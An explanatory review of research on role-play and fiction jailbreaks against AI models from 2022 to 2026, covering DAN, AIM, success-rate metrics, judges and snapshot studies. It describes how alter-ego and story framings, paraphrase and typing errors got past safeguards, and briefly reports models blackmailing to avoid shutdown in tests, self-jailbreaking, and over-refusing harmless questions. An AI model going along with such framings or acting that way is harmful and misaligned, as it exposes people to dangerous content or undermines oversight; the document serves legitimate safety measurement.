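# How AI models' vulnerability to role-play and fiction jailbreaks changed, 2022 to 2026

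## Role-play jailbreaks and how their success is measured

A role-play jailbreak is a prompt in which a user asks an AI model to play a character, continue a story or join a game, to get an answer that its safety rules forbid. Users began sharing such prompts on Reddit and Discord soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The best known is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", in which the user tells the model to become another AI with no rules.

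In early 2023 these prompts often worked, but not on every model. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested four popular ones from a sharing site on 32 harmful requests. Against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, three of the four succeeded between 78% and 97% of the time. Against the newer GPT-4, the best succeeded 75% of the time and the worst never did. Against Anthropic's Claude v1.3, none succeeded more than 9% of the time.

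The old prompts rarely work on the leading models of 2026. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested six fixed disguises, including a DAN-style role-play, on two Anthropic models. Over 46,956 attempts on each model, the success rate was 0.17% for Opus 4.8 and 0.04% for Fable 5. These figures pool all six disguises, but even if every success against Opus 4.8 came from the role-play, the role-play's success rate would be only about 1%.

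People disagree about whether this decline shows that training has taught models to recognise a harmful request in any setting, or that developers have blocked wording anyone could look up. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expect prompts copied word for word from public sources to do worse, because companies patch the ones that circulate widely. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds that safety training uses relatively little data and tends to overfit to the patterns in it. Role-play still works against some models. When Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, attacked eight open-weight models, role-play and template prompts had the highest success rate of any category, 35.7%.

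Jailbreak success rates of 0.04% and 35.7% from the same year are not directly comparable, because they come from different models, prompts and rules for counting success.

### Safety training, refusals and jailbreaks

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge, including knowledge that developers don't want it to share. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions. They also include safety training, in which people or other AI models compare possible answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. For some requests, the preferred answer is to decline, which is called a refusal.

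Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, describes a mild example in which ChatGPT refused to explain how to pick a lock. When a user cast it as a villainous confidant and asked again, it described the tools and encouraged the user. The same prompt worked only occasionally on GPT-4.

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a harmful request by sending a modified version of it instead. Under this definition, a prompt counts as a jailbreak whether or not it works.

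Wei and colleagues offer two explanations for why jailbreaks such as role-play work. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a model both for following instructions and for being safe, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. DAN does this with a dense set of instructions on how to play a character. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in a form it has never learned to refuse. Their main example was text in a computer encoding, but an unfamiliar kind of story could plausibly have the same effect.

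### Alter egos, stories and games

In an alter-ego prompt, the user tells the model that it is now a different character, free of rules, and then asks that character the harmful questions. The same prompt can be reused for any number of questions, which makes it easy to share. Such prompts also tend to be long. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts of all types from the web and found a mean length of 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), about one and a half times that of ordinary prompts. Developers can presumably spot a long text easily when thousands of people paste it unchanged.

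Fictional framing means placing a harmful request inside a story, script, scene or game. In a story or script, the model acts as the author, and the user asks for a scene in which the characters' words or actions contain the harmful material. In a game, the user sets rules that make the harmful answer a move. Neither approach needs to give the model a new identity, and a user can write a new story or game for each question.

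Researchers classify these attacks differently. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) has one heading for role play, which includes playing an "unfiltered AI", and another for jokes, stories and imagined scenarios. It puts games under a third heading, with requests that pose as academic research. *JailBound* (2026) groups fictional, educational, role-play and administrative settings as "scenario nesting". An early classification, *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), used the single label "pretending", but also found pretence in many of the prompts under its other two labels. A success rate for "role-play" in one study can therefore include attacks that another study puts in a different category, and real prompts often mix the types.

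### Why models cannot refuse all role-play

Refusing every request to pretend would be a crude fix for role-play jailbreaks, because most of those requests are harmless. Of the 15,140 prompts that Shen and colleagues gathered from prompt-sharing communities, users had marked only 9.28% as jailbreaks, even though the sources included forums devoted to jailbreaking. Another source was a set of 166 prompts that assign the model a role, such as storyteller or English translator, and only two of them were jailbreaks.

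Claude v1.3 came close to the crude fix of refusing role-play regardless of the request. Wei and colleagues saw evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and its scores against the popular jailbreak prompts were excellent. But it also refused a harmless control question when the question was placed inside one of those role-plays. It seems to have reacted more to the role-play than to the question, which would make it less useful to novelists and game designers.

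Developers say they do not want this trade. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses in training to describe the character it wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially" safe and treat excessive caution as a risk as real as harm. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, OpenAI wrote that people should be able to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". OpenAI later explained that the model should hold to hard safety limits when a user wants help making a bomb, but should generally play along when a user asks for a roast. The model has to judge what the answer would contain, whatever the tone or setting.

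### Attack success rate, baseline rate and resilience gap

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a study's judge counts as having produced the harmful answer. By itself it can mislead, because models answer some harmful questions without any trick. The baseline rate captures this: it is the share of the same harmful questions that the model answers when a user asks them plainly, with no jailbreak. Maple and colleagues combine the two conditions in the resilience gap (RG):

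RG = safe-response rate at baseline − safe-response rate under attack

In an invented example, a model answers 10 of a tester's 200 harmful questions when asked plainly and 90 when the tester puts them inside a role-play.

| Invented example | Harmful answers | Harmful-answer rate | Safe-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 10 of 200 | 5% (baseline rate) | 95% |
| Inside a role-play | 90 of 200 | 45% (attack success rate) | 55% |

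The resilience gap is 95 − 55 = 40 percentage points. If every response counts as either safe or harmful, the attack success rate minus the baseline rate gives the same number, 45 − 5 = 40. In the role-play, the model answered at least 80 of the questions that it refused in plain form.

Real figures show why the baseline belongs in the calculation. Across their eight models and all the attacks they scored, Maple and colleagues found unsafe responses to 18.65% of jailbreak prompts. The same models gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of the plain questions, so the gap was 7.57 points, well under half of the headline rate. (The high baseline is partly by design, since the team kept only questions that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of 12 systems in an earlier screening.)

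A small gap can mean that a model resists jailbreaks or that it was unsafe to begin with. Because the gap is a subtraction, a model that already answers 60% of harmful questions without a jailbreak cannot show a gap above 40 points, however vulnerable it is.

Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain questions, so the difference can also be negative. Maple and colleagues do not yet know why. The models may have failed to understand the altered prompts, the scoring may have been wrong, or the models may have recognised the look of a jailbreak and refused whether or not the content was harmful. The last possibility is the same problem seen with Claude v1.3. The team therefore wants safety scores read together with capability scores, because a system that does nothing is, in their phrase, "vacuously safe".

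Studies also differ in what they count. Franco counts every combination of question and disguise, so 7,826 questions under six disguises make 46,956 attempts. Wei and colleagues also report a figure that counts a request as a failure for the model if any one of 28 attacks works on it. GPT-4 failed on all 32 requests by that measure, although the best single attack worked on 94%. Timm and colleagues count universal jailbreaks, which are single jailbreaks that work on at least 75% of the harmful test questions in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

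### Judges

Each of these rates depends on a judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as a successful jailbreak. There is no agreed test for success. Maple and colleagues note that it can mean that the model did not openly refuse, that it made a real attempt to respond, or that it provided what was requested. The same answers can produce quite different rates under these three definitions.

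Wei and colleagues read the answers themselves and sorted them into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, without scoring accuracy. Larger studies use models as judges. Franco sent each apparent success to five models from five companies and kept it only if at least four classified it as harmful. Timm and colleagues used one model in three roles, to score whether the answer complied, whether it stayed on the attacker's topic, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. They then checked the results against 600 answers that people had labelled. Model judges count some failed attacks as successes and some successful ones as failures.

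Fiction is hard for any judge to score because a story can depict a crime without teaching anyone to commit it. Maple and colleagues use two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it gives usable help. For most types of harm, a 2 on either score makes the response a violation. A neutral narrative treatment gets a 1 on the first score, so it passes unless it also contains working instructions. The standard has no exception for narrative when the harm is sexual exploitation of children.

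### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack uses prompts fixed in advance. In an adaptive attack, the attacker, usually another AI model, reads the target's refusal, rewrites the prompt and tries again. Timm and colleagues call adaptive attacks "dynamic" and define them by this repeated search against the target. An attack is still static if a model rewrites the prompt once without seeing the target's reply, or if the follow-up messages in a conversation were prepared beforehand.

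Franco's fixed disguises succeeded 0.17% of the time against Opus 4.8, while the strongest adaptive method succeeded 8.52% of the time, about fifty times as often. Against Fable 5, the rates were 0.04% and 5.02%.

Franco also tested a static attack that uses new wording for each request. In this attack, called one-shot persuasion, an attacker model rewrites the request using tactics such as appeals to authority, hypotheticals or role-play, and gets no feedback. It succeeded 3.00% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.42% against Fable 5, in both cases more than ten times the rate of the fixed disguises. These rates are still low, but a test that uses only famous prompts will miss these successes.

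### Snapshots, models and products

Companies keep changing the systems they offer, sometimes without renaming them. A snapshot is a dated, fixed version of a model that researchers can retest. Without one, a prompt that worked in March and failed in June may have been tested on two different models. Wei and colleagues limited the problem by collecting all their data on each model within six days. Shen and colleagues tied one of their tests to the ChatGPT release of 6 November 2023.

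Even a snapshot specifies only the model. Customers use a product, which may also include filters, separate systems that screen the model's inputs or outputs. Giarrusso and colleagues describe these as safety layers around the core model. According to Timm and colleagues, companies that host their own models usually add defences beyond safety training. A refusal by the model and a block by a filter can look much the same from outside.

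Franco accessed the Anthropic models through a hosted service, so the 0.04% for Fable 5 applies to the model together with any defences around it and does not show that training was responsible. The eight models in the MLCommons test were open-weight. Maple and colleagues distinguish bare models from "guardrailed" systems, which have added controls, and expect the guardrailed systems to be more resistant.

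## Three views of what the decline shows

Old role-play prompts fail on the leading models of 2026, and there are three main views of what this shows. The learned-resistance view is that training has taught models to recognise harmful requests however they are framed. The blocked-wording view is that developers have blocked the known prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. The uneven-progress view is that resistance varies by developer, release and type of harm, and can fall as well as rise.

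Few researchers defend any of these views as a complete theory. Each view combines claims from several authors, and some authors' arguments support more than one.

### Learned resistance

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found lower success rates on newer models. They interpret this as a sign of "improved safety alignment over time" and think the trend is clearest within a single model family. Their claim is about jailbreaks in general, and it does not explain what the newer models have learned.

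On this point, the view relies on developers' accounts of their own training. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches models the text of safety rules and trains them to reason about those rules before answering. In principle, such a model can check whether an answer would break a rule, no matter which character is supposed to be speaking.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) took the idea further at OpenAI in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Earlier refusal training taught models to judge a request and then either comply fully or refuse. The team calls this brittle because a user can hide the purpose of a request. In their example, OpenAI's o3 answered a neutrally worded technical question but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

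Their replacement, safe-completion training, scores the answer. One model rates its safety (s) from 0 to 1, another rates its helpfulness (h) on the same scale, and the training reward is the product:

reward = h × s

Suppose a model responds to a dangerous request with complete working instructions. The safety score is 0, so the reward is 0 however helpful the instructions are. A bare refusal is safe but might score only 0.1 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.1. A reply that withholds the dangerous part and offers a useful alternative might score 1 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.7. Over many examples, training pushes the model towards the third kind of reply. OpenAI used this method to train GPT-5.

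This is probably the best argument for learned resistance. A story changes the request, but working instructions are just as usable when a fictional villain recites them. If the reward depends on what the answer contains, the villain's speech should score as badly as a plain list of steps. The request still matters somewhat, because under the same policy a user who states a clear intention to harm someone should be refused even general information that the model could otherwise give.

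Anthropic describes a similar goal in terms of character. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude's values to hold up under "role-play scenarios, hypothetical framings, or persistent pressure". They also ask Claude to weigh the value of creative work against the possibility that someone is using it as a shield. These are aims, and Askell and Carlsmith concede in the same document that Anthropic's training methods remain imperfect.

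Some evidence suggests that broad training of this kind carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional tests in which an AI could misbehave to reach a goal, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users on dilemmas they faced, reduced misbehaviour equally well, even though the conversations were quite unlike the tests.

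Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone. OpenAI has reported that rewarding a set of beneficial traits improves alignment broadly. If resistance to jailbreaks generalises in the same way, developers do not have to anticipate every story a user might write. But blackmail tests are not jailbreaks, so the learned-resistance view needs evidence that what models learn from this training transfers to jailbreaks.

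### Blocked wording

Timm and colleagues, of the research organisation FAR.AI, state the central claim of the blocked-wording view, which is that a famous prompt's "underlying mechanism" still works in new wording after companies patch the prompt. They designed their test around this expectation. They gathered techniques from papers, code repositories and online communities, and in most cases wrote their own version instead of copying a prompt. The resulting 67 building blocks, which include narrative and role-play framings, combine into more than 100 million different attacks. Blocking a thousand famous prompts would barely reduce that number. The mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described would leave this kind of gap.

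Work on blackmail tests suggests why fiction in particular might remain a weak point. Kutasov and colleagues think a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training does not cover a situation. In their tests, Claude seemed to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and to act as it expected an AI in that story would. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. An alter-ego prompt also gives the model a new name, and a fictional framing also opens a story, so both could plausibly trigger the same fallback, which a patch for DAN would not address.

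Developers acknowledge targeting particular attacks. Kutasov and colleagues call it "sensible" to train directly against a narrow problem such as one specific jailbreak. Askell and Carlsmith include alerts about "specific jailbreak patterns" among the extra guidance that Anthropic may give Claude. But both documents put more weight on broad principles, so they show only that patching is one of the methods developers use.

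The full blocked-wording view goes further and attributes most of the decline since 2022 to patching. Timm and colleagues give a reason for writing new prompts in 2026, but they do not make this broader claim.

### Uneven progress

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence makes the main argument that progress has been uneven. Franco compared three Anthropic models and concluded that robustness "does not monotonically improve from one version to the next", so a newer model can be easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces. Franco adds that fixing one weakness is "no guarantee elsewhere", and wants developers and customers to test each version separately on each type of harm.

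Timm and colleagues make the same kind of argument about companies. They describe safeguards that vary greatly by developer and field, so someone refused by one model can try another.

A company could release a model that is easier to jailbreak without having meant to weaken it. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that harmless training in maths or code can lead reasoning models to get around their own safety training. One way they do this is by making innocent assumptions about the user or the situation to justify answering a harmful request.

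Developers also want fewer needless refusals, and Askell and Carlsmith count refusing to engage with clearly fictional scenarios as a mistake. Franco points out that a model tuned to be less evasive will score worse on jailbreak tests for reasons partly unrelated to its safety training. According to Kutasov and colleagues, checks during the training of Anthropic's Claude 4 family found increased susceptibility to jailbreaks, among other problems, and the company later revised its safety training.

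Franco's view overlaps with both of the others. Franco credits modern safety training with largely closing the well-documented holes, such as encodings and fixed templates, but calls the remaining vulnerability "contextual, not lexical", meaning that the surviving attacks work through the situation they set up rather than through wording that a simple filter could spot.

The uneven-progress view is the easiest to defend because it only describes a pattern and leaves the cause open. It would be wrong if new releases resisted these jailbreaks better than old ones at nearly every company and for nearly every type of harm.

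### What each view predicts

Four tests could help to separate the views. The predictions here are inferences from the three positions, not forecasts that their holders have made.

| Test | Learned resistance | Blocked wording | Uneven progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old prompt, reworded | Fails about as often as the original | Works much more often than the original | Works on some models and some harms |
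| A harmless question inside an old prompt | Gets an answer | Gets a refusal | Depends on the developer |
| A harmful request in a newly written story | Succeeds little more often than the plain question | Succeeds much more often than the plain question | Works on some models and some harms |
| The next release of the same model | Resists old and new attacks at least as well | Still resists old prompts, but new ones work about as well as before | Improves on some harms and may get worse on others |

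For the reworded prompt, a tester rewrites an alter-ego prompt that a snapshot now refuses, keeping its strategy, and asks the same harmful questions. The result depends on how much the wording changes. A developer may have trained the model on hundreds of variants of DAN, so a light paraphrase might fail even if the underlying weakness remained. A failed paraphrase is therefore only weak evidence of learned resistance, but a successful one is strong evidence against it. The tester should choose the new wording before testing, because revising it in response to refusals would also measure the tester's persistence.

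Testers can learn what a model is reacting to by putting both a harmless question and a harmful one inside the same prompt. If the model refuses both, it is probably reacting to the prompt's wording, as Claude v1.3 seemed to do in 2023. If it answers both, it is still vulnerable. Only a model that refuses the harmful question and answers the harmless one behaves as the learned-resistance view predicts. Such a model might decline to play the character but still answer the harmless question, and this should count as answering. Askell and Carlsmith explicitly want Claude to feel free to rebuff attempts to change its identity.

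The learned-resistance and blocked-wording views disagree most about newly written stories, because developers cannot have blocked wording that did not yet exist. The resilience gap should be close to zero if training taught the model to recognise harm in any frame, and large if developers only blocked known prompts. One successful story would refute only an extreme version of the learned-resistance view, in which training never fails. A more reasonable version predicts a small gap that shrinks as training improves.

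A jailbreak's success rate can also be low because the model cannot follow its instructions. Huang and colleagues note that this is sometimes why smaller models resist complex jailbreaks. Testers can check for this by giving the model a harmless story of similar complexity.

A tester comparing two releases needs to use the same attacks and the same judge for both. The attacks need to include new stories as well as old prompts, because the old prompts would be expected to keep failing whether the model has learned to resist this kind of attack or only the known wording is blocked. The tester also needs to report results separately for each type of harm, because an average can hide a gain in one area and a loss in another.

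None of these tests can show by itself that training was responsible, because a good output filter could produce every result in the learned-resistance column. Such a filter would catch dangerous instructions in a story as well as in a plain answer.

### Which views can be true together

Learned resistance and blocked wording are hard to reconcile for a single model and a single type of harm, because a new story should raise the success rate only a little if the model has learned resistance but a lot if only particular wording is blocked.

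Both can be true across the industry. One company might train its models to judge the content of an answer while another patches famous prompts, which would make the overall record look uneven. The same mix could occur within one model, if training generalised well for weapons but poorly for fraud, or over time, if a company patched DAN in 2023 and introduced broader training two years later.

Uneven progress contradicts learned resistance only if learned resistance means that every release improves on the last. Huang and colleagues describe an overall trend, which can hold despite a few reversals. Suppose that new stories succeed 40% of the time on the first release, 15% on the second and 20% on the third. Huang and colleagues could fairly call this improvement over time, and Franco could fairly call it unsteady. They would still differ on whether a customer can assume that the fourth release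 will be at least as safe as the third.

The blocked-wording and uneven-progress views are compatible as long as some models remain vulnerable to new stories. They conflict if the blocked-wording view means that every model is still vulnerable. A model that refused new jailbreak stories, answered harmless questions placed inside old jailbreak prompts and had no separate filter would be a clear counterexample to that claim, even if every other company had only blocked known wording.

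## Why the DAN prompts of 2023 stopped working

The best evidence on why DAN declined comes from a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in November 2023. It refused most of the jailbreak prompts that had worked on earlier versions, but it also refused harmless questions placed inside those prompts. When researchers changed some of the words, many of its refusals disappeared. These results fit the view that the model was blocking certain wording much better than the view that it had learned to resist jailbreaks. The evidence on earlier and later models is thinner and more mixed.

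### How DAN arose and spread

DAN began with a 22-year-old college student named Walker, according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023). Walker had been reading a Reddit forum where people showed one another how to make ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal or a teenager, and wanted to know whether playing a character could also make it bypass its restrictions. In December 2022 Walker posted a prompt that did so. The post rose to the top of the forum, and other users copied and built on it. Many of DAN's answers were opinions and predictions that ChatGPT would normally decline to give, such as who killed President Kennedy, but at least one described how to torture someone.

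Within days, some users found that ChatGPT sometimes refused questions even while playing DAN, including questions about covid-19. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI was closing the loopholes they had found. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, but its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had told the Washington Post in December that the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week.

A model that plays DAN and still refuses a question is presumably refusing because of the question itself, as the learned-resistance view would predict. But these reports are weak evidence, because they come from forum users who typed different prompts into a product that kept changing.

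Users responded by rewording the prompt until it worked again, and numbered the results DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. By February 2023 Walker's circle had noticed that asking ChatGPT to pretend was no longer enough. DAN 5.0, which went viral, added a game that penalised the model for dropping the character. The numbered versions were in effect an informal test of whether the model could resist reworded prompts, and rewording kept working for several months.

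*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* tested four of these versions in spring 2023. The researchers asked 40 prohibited questions five times each, for 200 attempts per prompt, and judged the answers by hand. DAN 5.0 succeeded 93 times, DAN 7.0 196 times, DAN 8.6 197 times and DAN 9.0 all 200 times. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had noticed the older versions and started to ban them.

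DAN 5.0's total of 93 successes makes it look more effective than it was. Fifty of them came from the ten questions, out of 40, about political campaigning and government decisions, which the models answered every time, with or without a jailbreak. On the other 30 questions, DAN 5.0 succeeded in 43 of 150 attempts (29%), while DAN 9.0 succeeded in all 150.

The ban is a plausible explanation, but the test did not establish it. The researchers had no earlier measurement of DAN 5.0 on the same questions, so the prompt may have been weaker from the start. Their dates do not settle the question either, because they list 25 February 2023 as the creation date of both DAN 5.0 and DAN 7.0, although the Washington Post had described DAN 5.0 eleven days earlier.

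### What users shared during 2023

Shen and colleagues studied jailbreak prompts more broadly, sorting 1,405 of them, dated December 2022 to December 2023, into 131 families with similar text. About 91% of the families contained fewer than nine prompts, and a typical small family lasted 42 days. The larger families lasted 208 days on average, probably because users copied and adapted prompts that worked.

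The earliest family of prompts in the collection contains the original DAN and its close variants. Its first example dates from 8 January 2023, a few weeks after Walker's post, and its last from 11 October. Shen and colleagues suggest that continued patching by companies such as OpenAI may have ended it.

Their own tests leave some doubt about this. A sample of prompts from the 11 largest families, including DAN, still succeeded 67% of the time on the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5. The snapshot that resisted them came out on 6 November, almost four weeks after the last DAN example. Users may have given up on DAN because stronger prompts were available, or because the ChatGPT product had protections that the June snapshot lacked.

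The "Advanced" family of prompts, which appeared in February 2023, looked stronger than the original DAN family. Its prompts combined several tricks and averaged 934 tokens, against 426 for the original. Across the whole collection, jailbreak prompts grew longer over the year, with peaks in June, September and November, when OpenAI released major updates. Users seem to have added text to get past new defences. It is less clear that the extra text helped, since Shen and colleagues found only a weak correlation between length and success (0.156), which could easily have arisen by chance.

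Two of the larger families of jailbreak prompts appeared only after May 2023. One presented the conversation as an exception to the model's usual rules, and the other required answers in the form of a narrative. People were still posting both in mid-December, two months after the last DAN prompt. The narrative prompts are closer to fictional framing than to alter-ego prompts, so their appearance is consistent with users moving from characters to stories as the character prompts stopped working.

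However, the same pattern may have arisen simply because people who used the website FlowGPT liked interactive stories. Both late families appeared only there, as people were moving from Reddit and Discord to sites of that kind to share jailbreak prompts. From September onwards, such sites supplied more than three quarters of the new jailbreak prompts. Shen and colleagues also warn that the newest families were not necessarily the most effective.

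Some users believed that publicity made prompts stop working. Members of Discord groups asked one another not to post one family of prompts in public, to avoid detection, and those prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit. This was a reasonable precaution because OpenAI could read the public forums, but it does not show that publicity was why prompts stopped working.

### Tests on dated versions of the same model

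Snapshots allow a better test, and three studies compared snapshots of OpenAI's 2023 models.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested AIM ("always intelligent and Machiavellian"), the most popular prompt on a large jailbreak-sharing website. AIM combines an alter ego with a fictional framing: it sets up a hypothetical story and casts the model as an amoral chatbot. The team put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with and without the AIM prompt, and counted the direct answers.

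Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, and Shen and colleagues both tested collections of handwritten prompts on GPT-3.5, including the November snapshot. They used the same 390 questions, on 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. Shen and colleagues had generated the questions with GPT-4 and reviewed them by hand.

| What the researchers measured | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
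|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, questions inside AIM | 78% | 31% | not tested |
| GPT-4, same questions asked plainly | 21% | 5% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5, questions inside AIM | 100% | 96% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5, same questions asked plainly | 2% | 8% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5, questions that at least one of 24 handwritten prompts unlocked (Takemoto) | 77.2% | 66.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5, all attempts with 55 handwritten prompts (Shen) | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
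| GPT-3.5, same questions asked plainly (Shen) | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |

GPT-4 became much more resistant to the AIM prompt in the three months to June. The difference between its answer rate with AIM and its baseline rate fell from 57 percentage points to 26, while the same difference for GPT-3.5 fell only from 98 points to 88. OpenAI updated both models over that period, so it either did not make the same changes to GPT-3.5 or made them without the same effect.

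Chen and colleagues think OpenAI probably gave GPT-4 a stronger safety layer. Two other changes could also have weakened AIM without making the model better at recognising harm. The June version was generally more reluctant to answer, responding to 22.1% of the questions in a public opinion survey, compared with 97.6% for the March version. It was also worse at following some instructions. When asked to answer in a particular format, the March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%. If role-play prompts work by making instruction-following conflict with safety, as Wei and colleagues argued, a model that follows instructions less closely should be less likely to play a harmful character when prompted.

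The June results therefore do little to settle which view is right. But they show that one of the best-known jailbreaks still got OpenAI's best model to answer 31 of 100 sensitive questions, months after the jailbreak became public.

### Why two studies of the November snapshot disagree

For November 2023, Takemoto reports a success rate of 51.3% and Shen and colleagues report 10.3%, on the same snapshot and questions. The figures differ mainly because they measure different things.

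Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families, tried each of the 55 prompts five times on each question, and averaged the results of all 107,250 attempts. Takemoto tried 24 handwritten prompts on each question, using pairings that Shen and colleagues had already made, and counted the attack on a question as successful if any one of the prompts worked.

Both figures could describe the same model. For example, a tester might try 24 prompts on each of 100 questions and find that five prompts work on each of 50 questions, while none work on the rest. The success rate per attempt would be 250 out of 2,400, or 10.4%. Takemoto's method would give 50%, because it counts a question as a success if at least one prompt works on it.

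The example also shows how uneven the successes must be. If every attempt had an independent 10.3% chance of working, the share of questions that fell to at least one of 24 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.103)²⁴ ≈ 93%

Takemoto's figure is much lower than that because the successes were concentrated in certain topics. In November, at least one handwritten prompt worked on every legal and political lobbying question and on more than 90% of the financial and health questions, but on 10% or less of the questions about fraud, malware, illegal activity and physical harm. GPT-3.5 already answered many of the legal and political questions when Takemoto asked them plainly, so a good part of the 51.3% has little to do with jailbreaks.

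The counting rule does not explain everything. Takemoto also measured a baseline rate, counting a question if the model answered it at least once in 25 plain attempts. With the same judge, this rate cannot be lower than the per-attempt average. Yet Takemoto's November baseline was 34.4%, below the 41.6% average that Shen and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that Takemoto's judge was stricter. The two studies also used different selections of handwritten prompts.

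The per-attempt average better shows how the old prompts fared, because it describes the result a user could expect from pasting in one of them. Takemoto's rate better describes the results for a user who works through a collection of two dozen. That user's success declined gradually, though on the most dangerous topics the collection had become nearly useless.

### A harmless question inside an old prompt

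In the November results, GPT-3.5 answered fewer questions with the old jailbreak prompts than without them. Shen and colleagues found that it answered 41.6% of the questions when they asked plainly and 10.3% when they used a jailbreak. The safe-response rate therefore rose from 58.4% at baseline to 89.7% under attack, a resilience gap of −31.3 points.

On the November snapshot, the attack success rate fell to a quarter of the baseline, which is the rate at which the model answers the same questions without the role-play. Learned resistance would not produce this result by itself. A model that ignored the role-play and responded only to the underlying question should answer about as often as it does without the role-play, so its attack success rate should fall only to about the baseline.

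A proponent of the learned-resistance view could reply that pasting in a jailbreak reveals something about the user's intentions, so a careful model might refuse a borderline question about investments or the law that it would otherwise answer. This is a fair point, and OpenAI's later training policy treats a user's stated intentions as relevant.

Better judgment about harm can't explain all of the refusals. Shen and colleagues put harmless questions, such as the sum of 1 and 1, inside the jailbreak prompts that no longer worked, and OpenAI's November snapshot still refused to answer. Answering that question is harmless whatever the user's intentions, so the model or something in front of it must have been reacting to the jailbreak prompt. Claude v1.3 had behaved in much the same way earlier in the year. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard against jailbreak prompts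 without announcing it.

The steady baseline rate supports the same conclusion. GPT-3.5 answered about 41% of the plain questions in March, June and November. If OpenAI had taught the model to recognise harm better in general, some of that improvement should have appeared in its responses to these questions. The rate is an average over 13 topics, so it could hide changes that cancelled out, but it gives no sign that the model's judgment improved overall.

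### Changing a few words

Shen and colleagues then altered the old prompts and retested them on the November snapshot. They used automatic translation into another language and back, two kinds of paraphrase by an AI model, and random typing errors.

| Change to the old prompts | Average success rate | Success rate of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 47.7% |
| Translation there and back | 34.4% | 60.0% |
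| AI paraphrase, first method | 37.6% | 68.7% |
| AI paraphrase, second method | 35.9% | 71.4% |
| Errors in 1% of words | 26.9% | 51.7% |
| Errors in 5% of words | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| Errors in 10% of words | 27.9% | 85.7% |

Every method raised both rates. Typing errors in a tenth of the words raised the best prompt's rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. This is strong evidence against learned resistance in this model, because typing errors change neither a prompt's purpose nor the harmfulness of the question, and a model that had learned to recognise the harm should have been almost unaffected by them.

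The results do not fit a simple list of banned prompts either. A filter for exact copies would have missed a prompt with a single typing error, so the average should have returned to about the 67% of June. With errors in 1% of words it reached only 26.9%, and no method raised it above 38.8%, which is still slightly below the rate for plain questions.

Shen and colleagues also tested 129 lesser-known prompts from the smaller families, whose average success rate similarly fell from 61.4% in June to 16.2% in November. OpenAI could have found many of these prompts online, but they were far less prominent than DAN, so a safeguard that covered only famous wording should have missed more of them. Three prompts, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, kept success rates above 80%.

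The safeguard seems to have responded to a writing style common to many jailbreak prompts, and to have recognised that style less reliably as the wording changed. This blocking was broader than the users who numbered their DAN versions had in mind. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts are close in meaning to ordinary prompts that set up games and characters, so a safeguard that reacts to the style may also block people who only want to play.

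In the rewording test, Shen and colleagues found that an attacker needed an average of between seven and ten rewrites to beat the original prompt's success rate, and fewer than four for the best prompts. Some of the gain may therefore reflect persistence as well as new wording. Even so, this is very little effort compared with the work that went into the original prompts.

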